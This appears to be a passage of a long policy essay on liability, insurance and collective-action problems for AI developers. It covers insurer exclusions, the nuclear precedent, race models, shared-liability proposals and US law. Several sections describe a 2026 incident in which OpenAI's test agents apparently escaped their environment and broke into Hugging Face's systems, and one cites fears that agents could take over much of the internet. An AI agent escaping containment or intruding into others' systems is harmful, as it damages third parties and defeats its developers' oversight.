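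Many insurers have responded by preparing to withdraw cover. In April 2026 The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions during the year. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a mere allegation that AI was involved could leave a defendant uninsured. In July the organisation that writes standard American policy wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

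The withdrawal is less complete than the approval figure suggests. An approved exclusion only permits an insurer to remove cover, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Some ordinary business policies still cover physical injuries and property damage from defective AI.

Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, but they can also leave victims worse off. Under its standard contract, OpenAI owes a business customer no more than the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a small firm's chatbot injures someone, the firm may be uninsured and able to recover very little from the developer, so the victim may have to sue the developer directly.

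### What cyber insurers failed to do

Schwarcz and Wolff warn, based on more than two decades of cyber insurance, that even well-funded insurers may do little to make AI safer. Cyber insurers had companies fill in long questionnaires about their defences, but the answers often missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. More thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.

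The same practice would undo the benefit of compulsory insurance in Ramakrishnan's example. If the premium were $500 million under either regime, the developer would choose the basic regime and save $190 million.

Insurers also lacked good evidence about which defences worked. Their own claims records did not always show what protection a company had when attackers got in, partly because lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes did not want it recorded, fearing that opponents would use the information in court. Past claims were not always a good guide to future ones either. Ransomware attacks surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, after which insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

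Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers did more to limit their customers' liability than to prevent attacks, and they expect a similar result for many AI risks. They make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. They recommend compulsory incident reporting because insurers are unlikely to collect the data themselves.

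CSIS is more hopeful about insurers. Fire insurers founded the body that writes many American fire codes, and car insurers set up the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design. CSIS accepts the criticism of cyber insurance, but blames a lack of standards, incident data and independent inspections, which governments could help to provide for AI from the start. Some insurers already check AI systems themselves. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

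Both sides may be right about different risks. Fires and car crashes happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, and they could learn about a mortgage tool's errors in the same way. A catastrophe from a frontier model may have no precedent, so better reporting would help insurers with smaller incidents, but they would still have to guess at the largest losses.

### Paying twice for the same injury

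Expanding liability also expands the insurance that pays for it, and Mark Geistfeld argues that this can hurt the people liability is supposed to protect. In the abstract of "Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms", published by Robinette, Geistfeld points out that many injured people already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance often covers losses that are already insured. Customers pay for both policies, since the company passes on its premiums in higher prices. Strict liability would increase the overlap by making companies pay for many more injuries.

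Suppose a product causes $100 of medical costs per user each year, and health insurance already covers $80. If the developer also insures the full $100 and raises its price to match, each user pays for $180 of cover against $100 of harm. Few people would choose to buy the duplicate cover, even though it may pay them twice for the same bill. Geistfeld argues that strict liability leaves these users worse off unless the extra safety is worth more than the extra insurance. The overlap is smaller where health insurers can recover their money from the developer, although doing so has its own costs.

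This is a good argument about ordinary injuries to customers. It is weaker when the victims never bought the product, because higher prices then make the people who benefit from the product pay for the risk to others. It also doesn't help much with catastrophes that would overwhelm health insurers too.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident at a price electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, following the nuclear model.

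Nuclear liability laws usually channel claims to the plant's operator, so victims do not have to work out whether a pump manufacturer or a builder was responsible. In the United States, other companies can still be legally liable, but the operator's cover pays for them too. After a serious accident, the operator gives up the defence that it took reasonable care.

The operator of a large American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims beyond that amount,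 but it has not set aside the money. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. For large reactors, Congress later replaced that promise with the contributions from reactor owners.

Victims gain because they can claim from a large pool even if the operator is bankrupt. But most of the $16 billion in cover would come from companies that had nothing to do with the accident, and a similar AI scheme would have far fewer companies to contribute. Five frontier developers would each have to guarantee $3.2 billion to reach the same total.

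CSIS points to other differences. Reactors are at known sites, one agency supervises them, and an accident happens in one place. A defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and officials might struggle to decide which losses belonged to the same event. Channelling could also make those businesses careless. A hospital that used a medical chatbot against its developer's warnings would have less to fear if the developer always paid. Channelling makes more sense when the harm begins on the developer's own systems, as it did in July.

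### Whether caps subsidise risk

The usual objection to a liability cap is that it subsidises dangerous activity. If Ramakrishnan's developer had to insure only the first $16 billion of damage, accurate premiums would be $160 million, $80 million and $16 million for the three regimes. Its total costs would be $170 million, $130 million and $216 million, so it would choose the advanced regime, which has the lowest total. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $184 billion of the loss from a catastrophe. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the subsidy would be worth $920 million.

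The cap's effect on safety depends on how careful the developer would be without it. The $5 billion developer with no insurance chose the basic regime, so compulsory insurance up to a cap makes it more careful. But a developer worth $852 billion would have chosen the comprehensive regime under unlimited liability, so the cap makes it less careful. A legislature could limit this effect by capping the compulsory insurance but not the liability, which would leave the developer's own assets at risk above the insured amount.

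A regulator licenses and inspects every nuclear plant, so safety in that industry does not depend on liability alone. Copying the nuclear liability cap for AI without similar supervision would leave out an important part of the precedent. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and independent inspections that would give insurers better information.

### The state as insurer of last resort

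Cristian Trout has proposed a way for the government to cover these losses while charging developers for the protection. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he recommends limited strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modelled on nuclear power. He expects insurers facing rare but enormous losses to do more than cyber insurers did to study how accidents could happen and monitor the companies they cover.

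Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for harms too large for any insurer. The government would cover the damage and charge each developer a fee based on the risk. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would pay the fee before any accident, so it could not escape the cost by going bankrupt afterwards. Punitive damages for near misses, by contrast, can be imposed only after a smaller accident.

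Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that attracted contributions from several developers.

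The proposal answers the objection about subsidies only if the fees are accurate. The survey method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they may all be wrong. Fees also have to fall when a developer becomes safer. If the experts could not tell the comprehensive regime from the basic one, both would carry the same fee, and the developer would choose the cheaper regime. Cyber insurers similarly failed to reward safety when they based premiums on revenue. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for low fees, and a government eager for rapid progress in AI might agree to them.

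Under Trout's programme, a rich country could probably pay for $200 billion of damage, so victims would benefit from the promise of compensation and developers would have a reason to reduce their fees. But after a catastrophe that destroyed the government, nobody would be left to pay compensation. The fee for that risk would work only as a tax, and would face Weil's objection that the danger is too hard to estimate.

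## Can liability solve a collective action problem among AI developers?

Competition, like insolvency, may lead a developer to take too little care. A company that delays a model for testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower race. Damages can change this only if developers expect to pay for most of the harm they cause.

### A race between two developers

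Suppose two developers must each choose between a careful schedule and a fast one. The table shows, with invented figures, what either developer would earn from each choice.

| | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful schedule | 50 | 10 |
| Fast schedule | 80 | 45 |

Each developer that goes fast also causes expected harm of 40 to outsiders. Without liability, a developer earns more by going fast whatever its rival does. It earns 80 rather than 50 if the rival is careful, and 45 rather than 10 if the rival goes fast. Both therefore go fast and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. Outsiders bear total expected harm of 80.

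If each developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, going fast would earn only 40 against a careful rival and 5 against a fast one. Being careful would still earn 50 and 10, so both would choose it without needing an agreement or any trust in each other.

But a developer may expect to pay much less than the full 40, because victims may be unable to trace the harm or prove carelessness, and the company may run out of money. Under negligence, if courts found the fast schedule unreasonable only half the time, expected damages would be 20.

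| Expected damages for going fast | Earnings against a careful rival | Earnings against a fast rival | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 35 | Both go fast |
| 20 | 60 | 25 | Both go fast |
| 32 | 48 | 13 | Each does what it expects its rival to do |
| 40 | 40 | 5 | Both are careful |

In this example, expected damages must exceed 35, almost 90% of the harm, for care to be the better choice regardless of what the rival does. Between 30 and 35, a developer prefers to do the same as its rival, whether that means being careful or going fast. A promise to be careful becomes believable in this range because neither developer gains by breaking it first. So liability too weak to end the race by itself could still help an agreement hold.

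Now suppose one developer is in a country where no court will make it pay for harm, so it goes fast. The other developer still faces full liability and earns 10 by being careful or 5 by going fast, so it chooses to be careful. Expected harm falls from 80 to 40, but nobody compensates the remaining victims, and the careful developer earns 10 while its rival earns 80.

The careful developer's government may not like this result much either. If all the harm falls on its own citizens and it ignores the foreign company's profits, the country loses 30 overall with liability, compared with 35 without it. A government could easily give up such a small advantage under pressure from a company that is losing its market.

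### Research on AI races

These payoffs represent the race as a single choice between two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

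A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of the *n* teams will choose

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk disappears.

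The teams take these risks even though a disaster would hurt them too. The model has no courts, but one can add a penalty for the team that causes the disaster. By the same calculation, a penalty as large as the prize for winning would cut the risk from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 30% with five. Damages could therefore slow this kind of race as well, but a court would have to collect them from a team that had just lost everything.

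In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if everyone defects, little to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and little to lose from being careful alone. Liability mainly reduces the gain from exploiting a careful rival, which full damages cut from 80 to 40 in the two-developer example. It doesn't help a developer that is careful alone, which still earns 10.

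### Whether competition really forces speed

All of this assumes that being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, warn that it may not be. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer. Some business research suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

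A small change to the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a fast developer earns 48 against a careful rival, and the careful one earns 47 because it can copy most of what the fast one did. Both developers would then slow down for purely commercial reasons, even without liability, because being careful earns 50 rather than 48 against a careful rival and 47 rather than 45 against a fast one.

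The race can also take other forms. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes: both players race, both pause, both want to pause but fear being the only one, or the leader pauses while the other speeds up to catch it. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubts about whether there is a prize to win.

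Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July breach, and Anthropic had already delayed a model because of its hacking ability. These decisions show that competition leaves developers some freedom to slow down. But the pauses were short, and it is hard to say how long a company would accept falling behind its competitors.

Executives' beliefs about their rivals also matter. Elon Musk has said that he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided it was "happening whether I do it or not". A developer that thinks this way will move fast even if its rivals are willing to wait. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling for a similar reason.

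### What developers said in 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces most of the text. The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

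Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording. He had also talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory, said that companies had to coordinate "to survive".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan that September. The chief executive of Anthropic fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in the July breach but more capable could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

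1. Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what other companies do. This is what one would expect from the two-developer example, because admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than slowing down alone.

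Both statements show that people inside the companies believe they are in a collective action problem. The statements are weaker evidence that the problem is as severe as those people say, because the companies have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might welcome a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind.

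The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws came to a similar conclusion. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to slow frontier development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe. They had spent years on transparency and reporting rules and evidently did not think those rules were enough.

### Weil's own list of limits

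Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he doesn't claim it can do everything. The table summarises the problems he lists in *The limits of liability* (2024) and the alternatives he mentions.

| Problem | Why liability does little | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research | Other developers can use the results without paying | Prizes, subsidies and philanthropy |
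| Structural harm, such as election interference | Victims are unlikely to have a legal claim | New policies for each area |
| Races between developers | The link between one company's conduct and another's carelessness is too remote | None given |
| Catastrophes without earlier near misses | Nobody can sue until it is too late | None given |
| Foreign developers | Courts may be unable to enforce their judgments | Treaties |
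| Governments | They are often immune, and officials respond more to politics than to damages | AI systems designed to follow the law |

Weil's example of a race effect is a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Companies that are behind use the information to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the first developer pay for the consequences.

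Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how large this effect could be. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to 1. With enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster. If a publication halves that lead, the risk rises to 75%, even though the team that published has not injured anyone.

Weil's concession weakens his argument less if the other developers pay for the harm they cause. The leader would then pay for harm caused by its own rushing, and nobody would need to charge the company that made it rush. The concession matters more when damages are hard to collect, which is also when races are most dangerous.

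Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, made a similar point to the Canadian parliament's ethics committee. He called liability a useful tool but said it would not "ultimately solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that this was a little outside his expertise. He also doubted that separate liability rules for each industry would work for general-purpose models.

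### Dividing harm among many contributors

If several developers together create a danger, it seems natural to make all of them pay, and courts have several ways to do so. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. If two careless developers together caused a $100 million loss and one went bankrupt, the other would owe the full amount.

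Joint and several liability protects victims well, but many American states have limited it because it can be harsh on a party that was only slightly at fault. It also requires each defendant to have committed a wrong that contributed to the injury. A developer whose fast schedule merely worried its competitors has probably not done that.

In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), Delaware's highest court held both drivers in a street race liable for a crash, although only one of them had hit the victims' car. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI developers, because racing on a public road is careless in itself, while competition between companies is lawful and usually good for customers. To hold other developers liable, someone injured by one developer's model would probably need evidence that the others had encouraged it to skip safety work.

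Sometimes the victim cannot tell which company caused the injury. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers had developed cancer, which they blamed on a drug their mothers took during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and the women could not find out whose version their mothers had taken. By four votes to three, the court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. In dissent, Justice Richardson objected that they could win "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries.

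Market-share liability made sense for the drug DES because every company used the same formula. A company that sold 30% of the pills probably caused about 30% of the injuries. Frontier models differ in what they can do and how well their developers protect them, so a developer's market share is a poor measure of how much harm it causes.

The rule could even encourage a race. Suppose that the two developers in the earlier example have equal market shares and nobody can tell whose model caused the harm. Each pays half, however it behaved. Going fast now earns 60 against a careful rival, while being careful earns 50. Against a fast rival, going fast earns 5 and being careful loses 10. Both developers therefore go fast, even though victims receive full compensation. If each developer's share of the liability were proportional to its earnings, a fast developer with a careful rival would pay eight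 ninths of the harm, and being careful would earn slightly more than going fast.

A German climate case divided responsibility differently. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Peru, feared that a glacial lake would flood his home. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, matching RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution. In *Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), an appeal court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay such a share, even when the danger was on another continent. But he lost because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%.

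This approach looks promising for AI because a court could order developers to pay for precautions before anyone was hurt. But contributions to an AI race have no common unit like a ton of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect whoever emits it. Dividing the cost in proportion to computing power would charge a large, careful developer more than a small, reckless one. The approach would also require the danger to be fairly likely, which would be a problem for claims over a small chance of catastrophe.

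### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman expects the developers to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits, because one company's accident could cost all of them money.

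The model is the guaranty fund that American states use when an insurance company fails. The surviving insurers contribute money to pay the claims of the failed company's customers, usually up to a limit. Similarly, every owner of a large nuclear reactor contributes after a serious accident at any plant.

In the two-developer example, suppose each developer can pay only 20 of the 40 in expected harm it causes by going fast, and under the scheme its rival has to pay the other 20.

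| | Each pays only what it can afford | Rivals pay the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 60 for the fast one, 10 for the careful one | 60 for the fast one, a loss of 10 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 25 each | 5 each |

Going fast is still the better choice for each developer on its own, because the scheme makes its rival pay more but doesn't change what it pays itself. However, the scheme makes an agreement to be careful more valuable. If both developers switch from fast to careful, each gains 45, compared with 25 under ordinary liability. A careful developer also loses 60 if its rival speeds up, while the rival gains only 10. The careful developer therefore has good reason to pay for inspections or offer its rival something in return for slowing down. But the scheme depends on the developers being able to make and enforce agreements.

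It would also give them a reason to share safety research, because a developer that discovered a better precaution would save money if its competitors used it too.

Friedman discusses at length the worry that developers will be less careful if others share the cost of the damage. His main answer is that nobody else should pay until the responsible company has spent everything it has. He would allow exceptions if the company's collapse would make everyone less safe, for example because it was close to an important safety discovery. In those cases, other companies' payments could be loans that it has to repay.

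He adds that if a company does become more reckless, its rivals will have more reason to stop it. Evidence from insurance is discouraging on this point. In a 1997 study, Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith compared insurers' investments before and after states set up guaranty funds. They found that risk rose, though it should have fallen if the insurers had watched each other more closely.

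Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor owners set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. They had reason to fear that another accident anywhere would damage the whole industry, but they were also under pressure from their regulator.

Monitoring has a collective action problem of its own. Suppose one of five developers is taking a risk that would cost the other four 10 each. Stopping it would cost 12. The four would save 40 between them, but no single company would spend 12 to save itself 10, so each might wait for another to act. A joint inspection body could solve this by charging all of them.

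Such cooperation could also turn into collusion. Companies that meet to discuss safety might agree to keep prices high, or set standards that only they can afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under the rule of reason, which has courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would add an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, or it could protect collusive agreements too.

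The most serious objection is that the developers might all fail at once. When one insurer collapses, the others can usually keep selling policies and afford to contribute. An AI catastrophe might destroy most of every developer's value just when they had to pay an enormous bill. The scheme is therefore more convincing for a disaster that bankrupts one developer than for one that destroys confidence in the whole industry.

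### Developers beyond a court's reach

Neither ordinary liability nor Friedman's scheme works on a company that can ignore the judgment. Weil warns that strict rules in one country may cause developers to move to another. A developer can still be liable for injuries it causes in other countries, but if it has no property in the victims' country, the victims may have to ask a court in its home country to enforce the judgment.

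Such cases are complicated even when the injury is simple. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. A court would have had to decide whether it had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. The mayor did not pursue the claim. Tran adds that countries award different amounts for the same injury and that some have much weaker courts than others.

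Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which binds the European Union among others, already requires this in many civil cases. Its rule on physical injury and property damage covers a judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country where the court sits. A claim over a model that a developer trained and ran abroad might not meet that condition. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which Weil relies on for the largest risks.

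A government could require foreign companies to buy insurance or deposit money before they sell access to a model in its market, so that victims can collect compensation. This would not constrain a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because such a developer needs no local office or customers. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers worry about Chinese developers for this reason among others.

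### Agreements, rules and treaties

If damages are too weak to make care worthwhile, governments can try fining developers for going fast, even before anyone is hurt. In the two-developer example, a fine of more than 35 would be enough to make both developers careful if officials always caught a developer that went fast. If officials caught it only half the time, the fine would have to exceed 70.

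The companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this risk may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. A joint pause is harder to defend than joint testing because it delays products that customers want. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

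Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support, and he would prefer regulation because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* replies that heavy rules would protect established companies from new ones. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent. It says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is Amodei's brother-in-law.

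Fewer competitors might make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams usually increases the danger, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. But a few powerful companies would find it easier to influence their regulator, so the public would depend more on the regulator's independence.

Neither domestic liability nor a domestic rule can slow a developer in another country. Doing so would take a treaty. According to the New Indian Express, Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. But a country that signed a treaty might secretly develop AI faster than the treaty allowed, so the others would need a way to detect violations.

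The difficulty of verification limited earlier treaties too. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Later agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which each side could count by satellite. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Evaluators working inside the companies could tell the difference, but a government that considered AI a military secret might not let foreign evaluators in.

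Some agreements would be easier to check, such as an agreement to report serious accidents to other governments, which could examine the technical evidence without measuring how fast anyone was working. In the KU Leuven model, if the leader pauses while the other player speeds up, the second player changes its behaviour when it raises its estimate of how much a catastrophe would harm it, not when its supply of computer chips shrinks. Records of an accident might change that estimate in a country where no foreign court could make a developer pay.

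## Liability for AI in the United States and England

A developer has little to fear from a lawsuit if the law where the victim sues does not provide compensation for that kind of loss. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test because the victim took no part in OpenAI's experiment, nobody was physically hurt, and the main cost was repairing and checking computer systems. Hugging Face chose not to sue, but the next victim of an escaped agent may sue. Others have brought two lawsuits over the breach, both in California, so California law is the best guide to what an American court would do.

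### Negligence and financial loss

Carelessness may be easier to prove in a negligence claim than a loss that courts will compensate. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, but American courts seldom compensate financial loss unless it follows from an injury or property damage.

In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had forced thousands of households to leave their homes. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. The court rejected their claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, and it saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to the leak to be compensated.

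Hugging Face has a stronger case than a shop near the leak, because the agents attacked its machines directly. It could argue that a server is damaged property if an intruder has altered it so much that it needs rebuilding. OpenAI would reply that the hardware still worked. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court ruled against Intel over thousands of unwanted emails to its staff, because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working properly. That case concerned trespass, but OpenAI could use similar reasoning to contest a claim for the cost of checking machines that the agents had not touched. A business that lost work because it relied on Hugging Face's services would have a weaker claim than Hugging Face, similar to that of the shops near the leak.

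### Products and dangerous activities

Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because there was no sale. It matters more for agents on the market. The leading case on whether their software counts as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed her negligence and product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

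This distinction would help the victim of an agent that a developer had already released. A company complaining about a break-in objects to how the agent was built and contained, not to its opinions. But the ruling is only one trial judge's view, reached before anyone had proved the facts. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately (George Mason University, 2026), and the settlement in January 2026 ended the chance of a later appeal.

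Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a sale, so it could apply to an internal test. However, it covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face would again have to persuade a court that rebuilding a server is more than a financial loss.

### Hacking laws and what the company knew

Computer crime laws fit these losses much better. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue once its losses reach $5,000, and those losses include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, also covers the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything.

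A claim is difficult because of the state of mind these laws require. The federal law requires intentional access, and Californian law requires that the defendant "knowingly" gained access or caused it. OpenAI intended to run the agents but did not intend them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The federal law also bars civil claims over the negligent design of software, so a victim can't argue instead that OpenAI built its agents carelessly.

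LASST, the non-profit that sued OpenAI in September, relies on the Californian law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but it still has to prove what people at OpenAI knew.

The warnings in late May are probably LASST's best evidence. Staff who saw agents reaching the internet knew that the test environment leaked, though perhaps not that the agents would attack anyone. LASST alleges wilful blindness as an alternative to knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined this as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Under that test, showing that OpenAI failed to follow up a warning would not be enough.

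LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST does not claim anyone hacked its own computers. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with an unlawful practice, which is presumably why LASST stresses the work it diverted. But a private claimant can't win damages under this law, only an injunction or the return of its own money.

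### Punitive damages against a company

If Hugging Face had sued, it could have asked for punitive damages as well as compensation. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a claimant does not have to prove that the developer wanted to hurt anyone. But an officer, director or senior manager must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. An engineer's decision to ignore the May warnings would not be enough unless the claimant could show that the decision reached the top of the company.

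Even then, federal law would limit punitive damages. If Hugging Face had lost $3 million, punitive damages limited to a single-digit multiple of that loss could not exceed $27 million, which is a very small sum for OpenAI.

### Why American lawsuits act like regulation

The threat of such an award still influences companies, because American procedure makes it easier to bring a case and find out what a defendant did. In most cases each side pays its own legal costs, whoever wins. A claimant's lawyer often works for a contingency fee, commonly about a third of the winnings, and gets nothing if the case fails.

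Suppose a victim has lost $2 million and has a 40% chance of winning, and each side's lawyers would do $600,000 worth of work. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings expects to earn about $267,000, less than her work is worth, so she should turn the case down. If there is also a 20% chance of $6 million in punitive damages, her expected fee rises to about $667,000, so the case is worth taking. The chance of punitive damages therefore lets lawyers investigate cases that would not be worth taking for compensation alone, including many that end without a punitive award.

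Those investigations can be extensive, because the rules on discovery require each side to hand over relevant documents and let its opponent question witnesses under oath before the trial. In August 2026, before anyone had sued over the breach, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to it, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning can expect a court to hold the destruction against it.

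A jury then usually decides whether the company was careless and how much it should pay. Companies find juries hard to predict, which gives them a reason to settle or change a product before trial. In March 2026 a jury held Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices, according to an announcement by Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that published *Ensuring AI Safety*. Lawyers suing AI companies make similar arguments about the design of chatbots.

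Few other countries combine all of these features. Together they let private lawyers do some of an inspector's work. But the lawyers choose their targets by the likely payout, so they are much more likely to investigate a chatbot linked to a teenager's death than a dangerous test that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Cases over chatbots

*Raine v. OpenAI* is one of a growing number of lawsuits over what ChatGPT said to vulnerable users. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of these suits, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge deal with questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product.

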